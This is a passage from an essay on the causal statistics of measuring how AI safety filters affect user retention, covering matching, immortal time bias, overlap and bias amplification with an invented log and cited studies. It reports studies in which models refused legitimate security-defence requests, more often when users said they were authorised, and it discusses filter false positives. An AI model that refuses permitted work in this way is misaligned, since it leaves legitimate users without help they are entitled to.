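The analyst can avoid this within a conversation by using only the prompt that the filter first acted on. Earlier conversations are harder to deal with, because a user blocked in March may have learned to write milder prompts by June, and a log that starts in June will show only the milder prompts. If the log goes back far enough, matching on the number of earlier blocks helps, and restricting the comparison to users with no earlier blocks avoids the problem more directly.

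### Comparing users instead of requests

If a study counts users as filtered once they have triggered the filter at least once, the filtered group will contain more heavy users, and some people are heavy users because of what they intend to do. If each request has an independent 5% chance of triggering the filter, a user who sends 10 requests has a 40% chance of triggering it at least once, and a user who sends 60 has a 95% chance. A determined user who keeps trying variations on a request may send 60 in the time a casual user sends 10. Intent then predicts which users trigger the filter, even though it doesn't affect the chance that any single request will.

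A user's requests are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Roberts and colleagues found that being censored made users more likely to be censored again. After the matched post, 25% of the censored group's posts returned the message "Weibo does not exist", compared with 20% for the uncensored group, although the two groups had not differed beforehand. Censors may have flagged the users for closer scrutiny, or the users may have responded by writing about more sensitive subjects, and the data fit either explanation. The same pattern could arise with an AI provider if its filter uses account history or if users escalate after a refusal.

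A user-level comparison has a further problem called immortal time bias. Someone who leaves after one request had only one chance to be filtered, while a filtered user must have stayed at least until the filter acted. The comparison therefore makes filtered users seem to stay longer, because it counts time before the filter acted, when by definition they could not yet have left.

*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Winners have to survive from their discovery until the award, but the scientists they are compared with do not have to survive that long. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a study of 22,620 patients who had been hospitalized with chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled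 a prescription within 90 days of discharge, so a patient who died in the second week without filling one counted as a non-user. After adjustment for several covariates, the users' death rate appeared to be 29% lower.

The bias can be large even when the filter has no effect on how long users stay. Suppose that all users are alike, each request has a 5% chance of triggering the filter, and each user has a 10% chance of leaving for good after any request, whether or not the filter acted. Users who ever trigger the filter then send an average of 15.9 requests, compared with 6.9 for users who never do.

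Starting the count at the first block for filtered users and at the first request for everyone else reduces the gap but does not close it. Filtered users send 9 more requests after the block, and the others send 5.9 more after their first request. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* calls the remaining bias "excluded" immortal time bias and describes it as less well known than the usual kind. The comparison group still consists of people who never encountered the filter, many of them because they left early. Yang and colleagues say the fundamental issue is the difference between those who survive until the exposure and those who do not, rather than how the analyst counts the time.

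The comparison works if both groups start at the same point. For example, the analyst could take everyone who reaches a fifth request without being blocked, then compare users whose fifth request is blocked with users whose fifth request gets through. Users in the second group stay in the comparison even if the filter blocks them later. In the calculation above, both groups send 9 more requests on average, which correctly shows no effect. The analyst can repeat this for the sixth request, the seventh and so on, and combine the results. Each comparison estimates the effect of being blocked at that request, compared with getting through it and possibly being blocked later.

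Aligning the starting points removes the bias that comes from defining groups by what happens later, but it does not make the groups' intentions the same. The users stopped at their fifth request may still differ in intent from those let through if the filter responds to account history or if the analyst's summary misses important wording.

### If the log records everything, there may be nobody to match

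Recording more could ease these problems, but it brings unconfoundedness into conflict with overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that investigators often argue that additional covariates make unconfoundedness more plausible, but say less about how those covariates make overlap harder to satisfy. With more information, the analyst can predict the treatment more accurately, and the propensity scores move towards 0 and 1. Many methods need strict overlap, which means that every score stays at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that with many covariates this requires the two groups' means to be nearly equal already, averaged over all the covariates. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, list the consequences for text, which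 can have thousands of dimensions, as an open problem.

For a safety filter, the conflict can be absolute. If the filter is a fixed function of the text and the log records all of that text, every propensity score is exactly 0 or 1, just as with a stored risk score and a fixed cutoff:

T = f(X), so e(X) = 0 or e(X) = 1

With a fixed filter, X determines T, so unconfoundedness holds trivially because intent adds no information about T once X is known. But no filtered request has an unfiltered counterpart with the same text. A fixed filter would have stopped all 200 identical requests in the opening example or none of them, so stopping only half required some randomness.

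Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show what happens when prediction is very good without being perfect. They study the effects of wording on readers, but their bound applies to any summary of a text and any yes-or-no treatment. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the summary. For any margin α between 0 and ½,

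P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R / α

Even the best classifier errs on at least a fraction α of texts with propensity scores between α and 1 − α, so if its overall error rate is low, few texts can have such scores. For example, if a classifier can predict the filter's decisions from an embedding with 1% error, at most 10% of requests have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

The analyst also can't use the error rate R to check whether the summary contains the right information. Neubrander and colleagues compare R with the error rate of predicting treatment from the true confounders alone. A higher R means that the summary has missed some confounding, and a lower R means that it has encoded the treatment itself. But nobody knows the error rate for the true confounders, so the analyst doesn't know what R should be.

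They solve this by removing the words that define the treatment before building the summary. For example, if the treatment is positive language in a product review, they mask words such as "loved" and "hated" and use the rest for adjustment. This works less well for a filter, because the words that trigger it, such as "exploit", may also be the best evidence in the log of what the user intends. Masking them would restore overlap by discarding information that the analyst needs for unconfoundedness. Neubrander and colleagues object similarly to methods that erase all information about treatment from a summary, since confounders predict treatment by definition.

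Predictable filtering has already limited what analysts can estimate from real logs. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's data, and nearly half of those prompts had estimated refusal probabilities above 0.9. This left too little variation for a precise estimate, so Kireyev excluded the model from the main results.

### Why was only one of them filtered?

In the invented log, security users have a propensity score of 0.61, which leaves plenty of unfiltered users to match with filtered ones. If the filter is a fixed function of the prompt, this overlap exists only because "security" covers many different prompts. The filter stopped 61% of those users and let 39% through because they wrote different things, and the analyst ignored that difference when matching them.

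For any matched pair, the analyst should ask why the filter stopped one user and not the other. The pair is useful if the reason is chance, but if the reason is related to intent, the pair carries the bias that matching was supposed to remove.

Some of the reasons a filter treats similar users differently are close to chance. A model that samples its responses at random may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A provider may update its classifiers, so that a prompt stopped in June gets through in October. The update is harmless to the comparison if similar people send the prompt in both months, but less so if news of it brings in people who had given up. Some filters also read everything the model reads, so an ordinary web search could return a page that triggers the filter for one user and not another.

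Other reasons seem random but are related to what the user is doing. An uploaded file can trigger the same filter as a search result, but the user chose the file, and it probably belongs to their current project. Even random sampling can depend on the user. One of the public sites in Kireyev's data let people change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are, but did not record their choices. Kireyev notes that the kind of user who adjusts such settings could be a hidden source of confounding.

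Reading the pairs can help with this sorting. Roberts and colleagues recommend it, and describe their own matches as a way to find the censors' mistakes. In one published pair that fits this description well, both posts contain the same passage predicting military control, a curfew and an internet cutoff, but the censors removed only one. Another pair concerns protests in the city of Shifang. The removed post describes restaurant owners refusing to serve the police, while the other reports that the local government has cancelled the industrial project at issue. It is hard to believe that the censors chose between these two posts by accident, or that their writers would have gone on to behave alike.

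Identical prompts rule out wording as the reason for the difference in filtering, but they rule out nothing else. If the filter reads only the prompt and has a random component, an identical pair is close to a small experiment. If the filter also uses account trust signals, the two prompts might come from one user the provider trusted and one it did not, and the analyst could not tell this from the text.

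## How large is the error, and which way does it point?

Suppose intent has only two values, U = 1 for ill-intentioned users and U = 0 for benign ones, and that it is the only confounder missing from the log. A short formula then gives the exact bias that it causes. Take a group of users who all have the same X. Let p₁ be the share of ill-intentioned users among those the filter stopped, and p₀ the share among those it let through. Let μ(ill) and μ(benign) be the two kinds of user's average Y(0), the outcome without the filter. Without the filter, the stopped users would have averaged

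p₁ × μ(ill) + (1 − p₁) × μ(benign)

The users who got through actually averaged

p₀ × μ(ill) + (1 − p₀) × μ(benign)

Matching uses the second average in place of the first, so the bias is the difference between them:

bias = (p₁ − p₀) × [μ(ill) − μ(benign)]

The first factor is the intent gap between filtered and unfiltered users who look alike in the log. The second is the difference in behaviour between ill-intentioned and benign users. If either is zero, hidden intent causes no bias. The overall bias is the average of the group biases, weighted by the number of filtered users in each group.

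VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, proved a general version that also covers hidden variables with many values. It applies whether the analyst used matching, weighting or regression. The second factor doesn't have to be a causal effect of intent. If ill-intentioned users return less often only because they tend to have newer accounts, and the log omits account age, the bias is the same.

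VanderWeele and Arah apply the formula to a Danish study that used propensity scores to match men exposed to the sedative phenobarbital before birth with unexposed men. The study estimated that the drug lowered the exposed men's scores on a military intelligence test by 4.77 points, but it had not measured their parents' intelligence. If each extra point of parental intelligence added 0.3 points to a son's score, the two groups' parents would have to differ by 15.9 points to explain the whole deficit. VanderWeele and Arah thought such a large difference unlikely because the test's standard deviation was about 11. There is no comparable scale for chatbot users' intentions, so it is harder to judge how large a difference is plausible.

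### The hidden half of the invented log

In the invented log, one user in five is ill-intentioned on either topic.

| Topic | Intent | Users | Filtered | Return rate if not filtered | Return rate if filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Benign | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 70% | 60% |
| Ordinary | Ill | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 40% | 30% |
| Security | Benign | 4,000 | 2,200 (55%) | 50% | 40% |
| Security | Ill | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 20% | 10% |

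Ill intent lowers the return rate by 30 percentage points, a security topic lowers it by 20, and the filter lowers it by 10 for everyone. These rates reproduce the counts the analyst saw. For example, among filtered users on ordinary topics, 60% of the 200 without ill intent and 30% of the 350 with it return, for a total of 225.

On ordinary topics, ill-intentioned users make up 63.6% of the filtered group and 14.6% of the unfiltered group. Multiplying this 49.0-point gap by the 30-point difference in return rates gives a bias of −14.7 points. On security topics the shares are 27.9% and 7.7%, and the bias is −6.1 points. Weighting by the number of filtered users gives

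(550/3,600) × (−14.7) + (3,050/3,600) × (−6.1) ≈ −7.4

Of the matched estimate of −17.4 points, −10 is the filter's true effect and −7.4 is bias from differences in intent. The 95% interval, −19.8 to −14.9, excludes the true effect. In the matched pairs, 33.3% of filtered users are ill-intentioned, compared with 8.7% of their unfiltered matches. Matching widened this gap from 20.8 to 24.6 points.

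The bias is larger on ordinary topics even though ill intent raises the chance of being filtered by 30 points on both. Let π be the share of ill-intentioned users in a group, f(ill) and f(benign) the chances that the filter stops each kind of user, and e the group's propensity score. Bayes' rule gives

p₁ − p₀ = π(1 − π) × [f(ill) − f(benign)] / [e(1 − e)]

The denominator is largest when the filter stops half the group. It shrinks when the filter stops very few people or nearly everyone, which widens the intent gap. On ordinary topics the filter stops only 11% of users, so those it stops are mostly ill-intentioned.

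Making a filter more accurate can therefore increase the error in the matched comparison. Suppose the operator retrains the invented filter to stop 25% of benign security users instead of 55%, while still stopping 85% of the ill-intentioned ones. The intent gap on security topics roughly doubles, to 41.2 points, and the measured difference goes from −16.1 to −22.4 points. An analyst comparing the two periods would conclude that each block had become more damaging, even though the filter still lowers everyone's return rate by 10 points.

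In August 2026, for example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier to let through more everyday health and educational questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Matched estimates from before and after the update could differ only because the mix of filtered users changed.

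The bias also depends on how common ill intent is. A share of one user in five is probably far too high for most products. At one in a hundred, with the same filtering rates, the bias on ordinary topics would be about 1.8 points instead of 14.7.

### The direction depends on the outcome

If the filter stops ill-intentioned users more often than benign users who look the same in the log, the intent gap is positive. The sign of the bias then depends on how ill-intentioned users differ from benign users on the chosen outcome when the filter stops neither group.

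| Outcome | If ill-intentioned users, when unfiltered, … | The matched comparison makes the filter look … |
|---|---|---|
| Returning next week | return less often | more costly than it is |
| Sending another message | send more | less off-putting than it is, or even engaging |
| Later misuse | misuse the model more | less protective than it is |
| Satisfaction rating | give similar ratings | about right |

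Suppose the outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation, and the filter lowers this by 10 points for everyone. Suppose also that ill-intentioned users are 50 points more likely to send one even when they get an answer, because they are working through a series of related requests. With the intent gap of 24.6 points, the bias is +12.3 points, so the matched estimate is +2.3 points and the filter appears to raise engagement when it actually lowers it.

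The filter causes retries after a refusal, so they are part of its effect on the people it stops and not a bias in the comparison. Even a benign user may send an extra message by following Anthropic's advice to edit a blocked request or send it to a less capable model. The filter then increases the message count, although few operators would call that a benefit. Both this effect and bias may be present in the same log, and an analyst who sees only a positive estimate, like the one that Kireyev attributes to persistent users, can't tell how much each contributed.

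For retention, even the sign of the second factor is uncertain. Some ill-intentioned users can turn to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Others return after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, was refused, and later came back with status reports on a broader programme. Benign users' reactions also vary. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, some participants came to accept the refusal, while another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. These are all reactions to being refused, but the formula also depends on how such users would have behaved if the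 model had answered.

The intent gap could also be negative. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three older models refused 12.2% of them, even though every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of requests when students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% when they did not. Rewriting the refused requests without that statement lowered the refusal rate on the same set of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. Anthropic warns that sophisticated malicious users make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a filter stops defenders who state their purpose and misses attackers who disguise theirs, every direction in the table above would reverse.

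### Does intent change the outcome at all?

The second factor would be zero if benign and ill-intentioned users responded alike. The best evidence that they do comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a particular motivation for a neutrally worded query. For a question about preventing network intrusions, the benign role was an IT specialist protecting a company, and the malicious role was a hacker looking for defences to bypass. The chatbot gave either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, all written in advance. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales, making 3,840 query-response pairs.

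Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and willingness to use the chatbot again by 2.98. Partial compliance, which gave general information without actionable details, lowered them by only 1.41 and 1.21. Motivation explained almost none of the variance in either rating (0.000 to three decimal places).

That last figure comes from an analysis that also held constant what participants thought the chatbot should have done and how well the reply matched their expectations. Motivation could influence the ratings through either of these, so the analysis may understate its total effect. A second regression leaves them out. Adding up its terms shows that people with a malicious role rated a full answer 0.33 points lower on satisfaction than people with a benign role. With the intent gap from the invented log, the bias would be

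0.246 × (−0.33) ≈ −0.08 points

This is tiny compared with the 3.45-point cost of a flat refusal. If real users resemble these participants, hidden intent is a minor problem for a matched comparison of satisfaction ratings. (Operators would still have to worry about who leaves a rating, since a user who quits after a block may never give one.)

The result is much weaker evidence about behaviour. Participants got only one reply to each query, so they couldn't rephrase it and try again, and the study measured their willingness to use the chatbot again only through a survey. They were also playing a role, so a refusal didn't disrupt any real plan, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in role.

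Even with better role-playing, the experiment would differ from a real log because Zheng and colleagues assigned the motivations, so the people playing hackers were otherwise similar to those playing IT specialists. In a real log, people who want to break into a network may also have more accounts, more experience with other models, or a single job to finish before they leave. The bias formula includes any of these differences that the log doesn't record. Ill-intentioned users could therefore leave much sooner than benign ones even if motivation itself had no effect on how long people stay.

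### The average can hide the effect on benign users

Removing the bias would still leave the operator with a single average for two kinds of user. The invented filter stops 2,400 benign users and 1,200 ill-intentioned ones. Its average effect of −10 points could arise in very different ways:

| Effect on benign users | Effect on ill-intentioned users | Average | Fewer benign users returning | Fewer ill-intentioned users returning |
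|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −10 | 240 | 120 |
| −15 | 0 | −10 | 360 | 0 |
| −5 | −20 | −10 | 120 | 240 |

The matched estimate would be −17.4 in every row, because the bias depends only on what users would have done without the filter. But the operator would probably not consider the rows equally bad, since losing a benign user is a drawback of the filter, while losing someone who wanted to attack a network may be a benefit.

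The distinction matters most when an operator decides how many false positives to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cautious tuning of the cybersecurity classifiers as a safety margin, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Narrowing the margin would mainly let through benign users, so Anthropic would need to know how blocks affect them. An average effect that includes determined attackers could overstate or understate the effect on benign users.

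The mix also varies by subject. According to Anthropic's billing rules for blocked requests, its false positive rates as of September 2026 were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models. An average over all of Fable 5's blocks would therefore combine these subjects with others where false positives are more common.

There is some evidence that refusals affect benign and malicious users differently. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for people with a benign role and 2.9 for people with a malicious one, counting all the terms in the second regression. Zheng and colleagues used the regression's interaction terms to conclude the opposite, that malicious users react more negatively. But those terms can't be interpreted alone, because the model also includes a term for whether the chatbot responded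 appropriately, and motivation and refusal together determine that term completely.

Using real logs, Kireyev estimated that a refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky prompts. The difference would make sense if refusals had a larger effect on benign users, but a risky prompt is a poor guide to intent. When the students in the cyber-defence competition used words such as "exploit" or "payload" and also said that they were authorised, the models refused half of their requests. An analyst who treated risky prompts as a sign of ill intent would wrongly class those students as malicious.

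## Can matching make the hidden difference larger?

Matching on topic makes the two groups in the invented log less alike in intent. Among all 10,000 users, 33.3% of the filtered and 12.5% of the unfiltered are ill-intentioned, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. After matching, the gap is 24.6 points. The estimate still improves because a security topic also lowers the return rate, and matching removes the bias this causes.

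| | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in share asking about security | 54.3 points | 0 |
| Gap in share with ill intent | 20.8 points | 24.6 points |
| Bias from topic | −10.9 points | 0 |
| Bias from intent | −6.3 points | −7.4 points |
| Total bias | −17.1 points | −7.4 points |

Each bias is the gap multiplied by the variable's effect on returning, which is −20 points for a security topic and −30 for ill intent. (The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

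The intent gap grows because topic and intent both affect who is filtered, and matching removes only the difference in topic. In the previous section's formula for the gap, the numerator is 0.048 for the whole log and for each topic, because one user in five is ill-intentioned everywhere and ill intent always raises the chance of being filtered by 30 points. The denominator, e(1 − e), is 0.230 for the whole log, 0.098 for ordinary topics and 0.238 for security topics. The gap is therefore 20.8 points overall, 49.0 on ordinary topics and 20.2 on security topics. Matching replaces the overall gap with the average of the two topic gaps, weighted by the number of filtered users, which is 24.6 points.

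Now suppose that topic had no effect on returning. A real log could easily contain such a variable if, for example, its two rows were a lenient and a strict version of the classifier, each handling half of the users, instead of ordinary and security topics. The raw comparison would then have a bias of −6.3 points, all of it from intent, and matching on classifier version would increase the bias to −7.4 points. Matching on topic would leave the bias unchanged if a security topic lowered the return rate by about 2 points.

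Matching can therefore improve the estimate even when it widens the hidden gap. It also doesn't always widen the gap. Suppose 10% of users on ordinary topics and 30% on security topics are ill-intentioned, with the same filtering rates as before. Topic now carries some information about intent, and matching on it reduces the intent gap from 31.7 to 28.4 points.

### Brooks and Ohsfeldt's simulated patients

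Brooks and Ohsfeldt (2013) argued in *Squeezing the Balloon* that matching on recorded covariates makes this kind of hidden imbalance worse. If two patients have the same recorded covariates but only one gets the treatment, something unrecorded must explain the difference. The more closely an analyst matches patients on recorded covariates, the more the remaining differences in treatment must come from unrecorded factors.

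The argument was tested on simulated patients. Each patient's gain from treatment depended on the value of a cure, the cost of treatment and several personal characteristics, only one of which was recorded for the analyst. Patients took the treatment if their gain was positive. Matching balanced the recorded characteristic but worsened the imbalance in hidden characteristics that were unrelated to it.

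Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, reran the model while studying the E-value, a measure of how sensitive a result is to hidden confounding. They varied how closely the hidden characteristics followed the recorded one, from not at all (0) to almost entirely (0.9), and simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 patients at each level. The true effect was 0.200, measured as a change in the log-odds of a cure. Their median estimates at four of the ten levels were:

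| Link between recorded and hidden characteristics | Unadjusted | Regression | Matching | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.262 | 0.267 | 0.263 |
| 0.3 | 0.358 | 0.247 | 0.264 | 0.271 |
| 0.6 | 0.393 | 0.217 | 0.246 | 0.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.205 | 0.235 | 0.411 |

Matching increased the hidden imbalance when the link was weak and reduced it when the link was strong. Even with no link, matching cut the error in the median estimate from 0.110 to 0.067, although it enlarged the hidden difference. At all ten levels, the median matched estimate was closer to the truth than the unadjusted one, and the regression estimate was closer still. The simulation therefore gives some reason to prefer regression to matching, but none to leave the data unadjusted. As the link strengthened, fewer patients had a comparable partner, so individual matched estimates became very unreliable. Their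 standard deviation rose from 0.064 to 0.491, more than twice the true effect. With a strong link, weighting no longer balanced even the recorded characteristic well, and its estimates were almost as biased as the unadjusted ones.

Ali, Groenwold and Klungel (2014), in *Propensity score methods and unobserved covariate imbalance*, replied that Brooks and Ohsfeldt's conclusions resulted from their assumptions about how patients come to be treated. In the simulation, a fixed rule decides who takes the treatment, and some of the hidden characteristics in that rule also affect the outcome. If chance had instead decided which patients with the same recorded covariates were treated, the reason for their different treatment would have had no connection with the outcome.

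The same objection applies to a filter that reads only the prompt and sometimes answers a borderline request by chance. If the filter also uses account history, the simulation illustrates a real risk.

In *Propensity score matching and unmeasured covariate imbalance*, Ali, Groenwold and colleagues (2014) ran their own simulations with yes-or-no variables. Matching improved balance on the recorded covariates but worsened it on a hidden covariate unrelated to them. The critics therefore agree with Brooks and Ohsfeldt that matching can worsen hidden imbalance, but the two groups disagree about how much analysts can conclude from this about propensity scores in general.

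### Why an instrument multiplies the bias

An instrument is a variable that affects who is filtered but has no other connection with the outcome, like the classifier version in the example above. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2010) briefly derives what happens when an analyst adjusts for an instrument. Bhattacharya and Vogt had found the result in 2007, and Wooldridge found it independently.

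Let Z be the instrument, U the hidden confounder, T the treatment and Y the outcome. Scale each of them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that all the relationships are linear:

T = cZ + aU + noise

Y = τT + bU + noise

The true effect is τ, and Z is independent of U. The coefficient c is the instrument's effect on treatment, and c² is the share of the variation in treatment that the instrument explains.

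Without adjustment, the analyst measures how much Y changes with T. This equals τ plus b times a, the change in U that accompanies a one-unit change in T, so the bias is ab.

If the analyst adjusts for Z, the relevant quantity is the change in U that accompanies a one-unit change in T while Z stays fixed. Call it β and write

U = βT + αZ + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with T and Z. Multiplying both sides by Z and averaging gives

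0 = βc + α

because Z and U are uncorrelated, while Z and T have a correlation of c. Multiplying by T and averaging gives

a = β + αc

The first equation means that α = −βc. Substituting this into the second gives a = β(1 − c²), so β = a/(1 − c²), and the bias after adjustment is

ab / (1 − c²)

Adjusting for the instrument therefore multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − c²). With c = 0.7 the factor is 1.96, and with c = 0.9 it is 5.26. If ab is zero, there is no bias to multiply, and in this linear model adjusting for the instrument only makes the estimate less precise. A strong instrument also limits a, the confounder's effect on treatment. Because T has a variance of 1, a² + c² cannot exceed 1, so with c = 0.9, a can be at most 0.44.

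Pearl explains the result with a case in which U and Z are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and T is their sum. People with T = 0.8 have an average U of 0.4, because Z accounts for half of T on average. People with T = 0 have U = 0, so the two groups differ in U by 0.4. If the analyst compares only people with the same Z, the difference in U rises to 0.8. Variation in the instrument Z acted like a partial lottery, moving people between treatment levels for reasons unrelated to U, and the adjustment removed that variation.

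The formula also fits the invented log. Topic is independent of intent there and explains 27% of the variation in filtering, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.27), or 1.37. Multiplying the original intent gap of 20.8 points by this factor gives 28.6 points, which is the gap left by a linear regression that adjusts for topic. Matching leaves a gap of 24.6 points because it gives ordinary topics, where the intent gap is widest, 15% of the weight, compared with 29% in the regression.

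#### When the variable also affects the outcome

Most covariates are not pure instruments. Suppose that Z also affects the outcome directly, by an amount d. The unadjusted estimate then has two biases, ab from the hidden confounder and cd from Z. Adjusting for Z removes cd and amplifies ab. If all the coefficients are positive, the adjustment reduces the bias when

ab + cd ≥ ab / (1 − c²)

which rearranges to

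d ≥ c × ab / (1 − c²)

To be worth including, the variable must have a direct effect on the outcome of at least 1.4 times ab when c = 0.7, and at least 4.7 times ab when c = 0.9. The better a covariate predicts treatment, the more it has to affect the outcome. Pearl calls the best predictors of treatment the most dangerous amplifiers.

#### Exceptions

Filtering is usually binary, and the outcome may be too, so a linear model is only a rough guide. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) proved in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* that amplification occurs in a much wider class of models, including when estimating the effect on the treated. When the instrument and the confounder are both binary, amplification occurs if each makes treatment more likely, their effects on the chance of treatment add up, and the confounder pushes the outcome in one direction.

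The invented log meets these conditions if topic has no effect on returning. Ill intent adds 30 points to the chance of being filtered on either topic, and it always raises the chance of the outcome, "does not return". The theorem then implies that matching on topic can't reduce the bias, which is consistent with the increase from 6.3 to 7.4 points.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With yes-or-no variables, Ding and colleagues found amplification in more than half of the possible combinations of treatment rates. In one exception, the instrument and the confounder each raise the chance of treatment from 10% to 40% but together raise it only to 50%. Adjusting for the instrument there moved the estimate from 0.0173 to 0.0172, slightly closer to the true effect of 0.0150. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the amplification, and in another of their examples adjustment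 increased the bias only from 0.0026 to 0.0027.

Pearl found exceptions too. If the confounder's effect on the outcome changes with the level of treatment, adjusting for an instrument can reduce the bias at some values of the instrument. Adjusting can also create bias where there was none, but only if two biases had cancelled exactly. For a filter, the first exception could matter if ill-intentioned and benign users react differently to being stopped.

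### Should a propensity score predict treatment well?

Pearl used the result to criticise how analysts choose covariates for propensity scores. Many had learned that adding covariates measured before treatment was harmless, especially if they predicted treatment well. He quoted D'Agostino, who wrote in a 1998 tutorial that researchers who could measure many covariates related to treatment could be fairly confident of approximately unbiased estimates. He also quoted Rubin, a co-inventor of the propensity score, who had called leaving out observed covariates "non-scientific ad hockery". Pearl answered that whenever some hidden confounding remains, predicting treatment more accurately increases the bias.

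Rubin had a good reason for his position. He wanted observational studies to imitate randomised experiments, which balance every characteristic that people had before treatment. But Ding and colleagues point out that, when there is a hidden confounder, a study is more like a randomised experiment if it doesn't adjust for an instrument. The instrument assigns some people to treatment for reasons unrelated to the confounder, as a coin toss would.

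Pearl prefers to rank covariates by their importance for the outcome. A score built from the direct causes of the outcome is safer than one built from the direct causes of treatment if there are hidden confounders, and gives the same estimate in large samples if there are none. Analysts who know which variables affect the outcome therefore lose little by following this advice, even when there are no hidden confounders.

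*Effects of adjusting for instrumental variables on bias and precision of effect estimates* (Myers, Rassen and colleagues, 2011) reports simulations of yes-or-no treatments with instruments, near-instruments (which predict treatment strongly but the outcome only weakly) and ordinary confounders. Adjusting for an instrument or a near-instrument sometimes increased both the bias and the variance, but in most scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. Myers and colleagues concluded that analysts should give priority to reducing unmeasured confounding, even at the risk of including an instrument.

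This seems right for most covariates in a chat log. A variable with c = 0.3 multiplies the remaining bias by only 1.10, while leaving out a real confounder can add much more bias, as leaving out topic does in the invented log. Young and Dillon's best model of who would adopt a Windows feature predicted adoption only weakly, so amplification could hardly have caused the errors in their estimates. But Myers and colleagues' reassurance is weaker for safety filters, because operators often store variables that predict filtering far better than anything in a medical record predicts a prescription.

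### The filter's own risk score

The obvious example is the risk score that the classifier gives each request. The score may predict filtering almost perfectly, and users who never see it can't react to it, which would make it a strong amplifier. An analyst who selects covariates by how well they predict filtering would probably choose the score first.

Steiner and Kim (2016) explain amplification in matching in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, and their explanation fits this case well. Suppose the filter adds a request risk score to an account risk score and stops the request if the total exceeds 100. The log contains only the request score. If two users both have a request score of 60 and the filter stops only one of them, the filtered user's account risk must be above 40 and the other user's must be 40 or below. Among users with the same request score, every filtered user therefore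 has a riskier account than every unfiltered user. Without matching, both groups would have included some users with equally risky accounts, because their requests had different scores.

Adding some randomness to the filter would weaken this pattern without removing it. Steiner and Kim also show that, in a linear regression, amplification is weaker when treatment depends on whether a continuous quantity passes a cutoff than when the treatment itself is continuous. Amplification can still matter for some filters, because a yes-or-no covariate that acts directly on a yes-or-no treatment can predict it as strongly as one continuous variable predicts another.

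There is a good argument for including the score anyway. It probably carries information about intent, since people who plan to do harm tend to write riskier requests, and matching on it would make the groups more alike in that respect. In the simulations by Ali and colleagues, including "instruments" that were associated with the hidden covariate improved its balance and reduced the bias, and leaving them out did the reverse. (By the usual definition, a variable associated with a hidden confounder isn't an instrument at all, though it may look like one in a log.)

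Whether the information about intent outweighs the amplification depends on how strongly the score drives filtering. Suppose the score is either low or high, each for 5,000 users, and that 10% of users with low scores and 30% of those with high scores are ill-intentioned. This is the same mix of intent as in the earlier variation, in which matching on topic narrowed the gap. The filter now follows the score much more closely:

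| Score | Benign users filtered | Ill-intentioned users filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 of 4,500 (1%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| High | 3,150 of 3,500 (90%) | 1,485 of 1,500 (99%) |

Before matching, 32.5% of the filtered users and 8.8% of the unfiltered users are ill-intentioned, a gap of 23.6 points. Matching on the score widens the gap to 28.2 points, even though the score is informative about intent. Almost all the filtered users have high scores, so matching compares them with high-scoring unfiltered users. Among users with the same score, the filter is still more likely to stop the ill-intentioned ones, and it stops so many high-scoring users that only 15 of the 365 who get through are ill-intentioned. If ill intent lowers the return rate by 30 points and the score itself has no effect on returning, matching raises the bias from 7.1 to 8.5 points.

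Steiner and Kim reach the same conclusion for linear models. When the recorded covariate is correlated with the hidden confounder, adjusting for the covariate removes part of the hidden bias, but the correlation can also increase the amplification factor. In one of their examples, the covariate had an effect of 0.9 on treatment, and adjusting for it could increase the bias even when its correlation with the hidden confounder was almost perfect.

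### Biases that had been cancelling out

Matching can also make an estimate worse even when it hardly amplifies the hidden difference. In the invented log, topic and intent bias the raw comparison in the same direction, since security users and ill-intentioned users both return less often. Suppose instead that security users are mostly professionals who rely on the product and return 20 points more often than users on ordinary topics with the same intent, with everything else unchanged.

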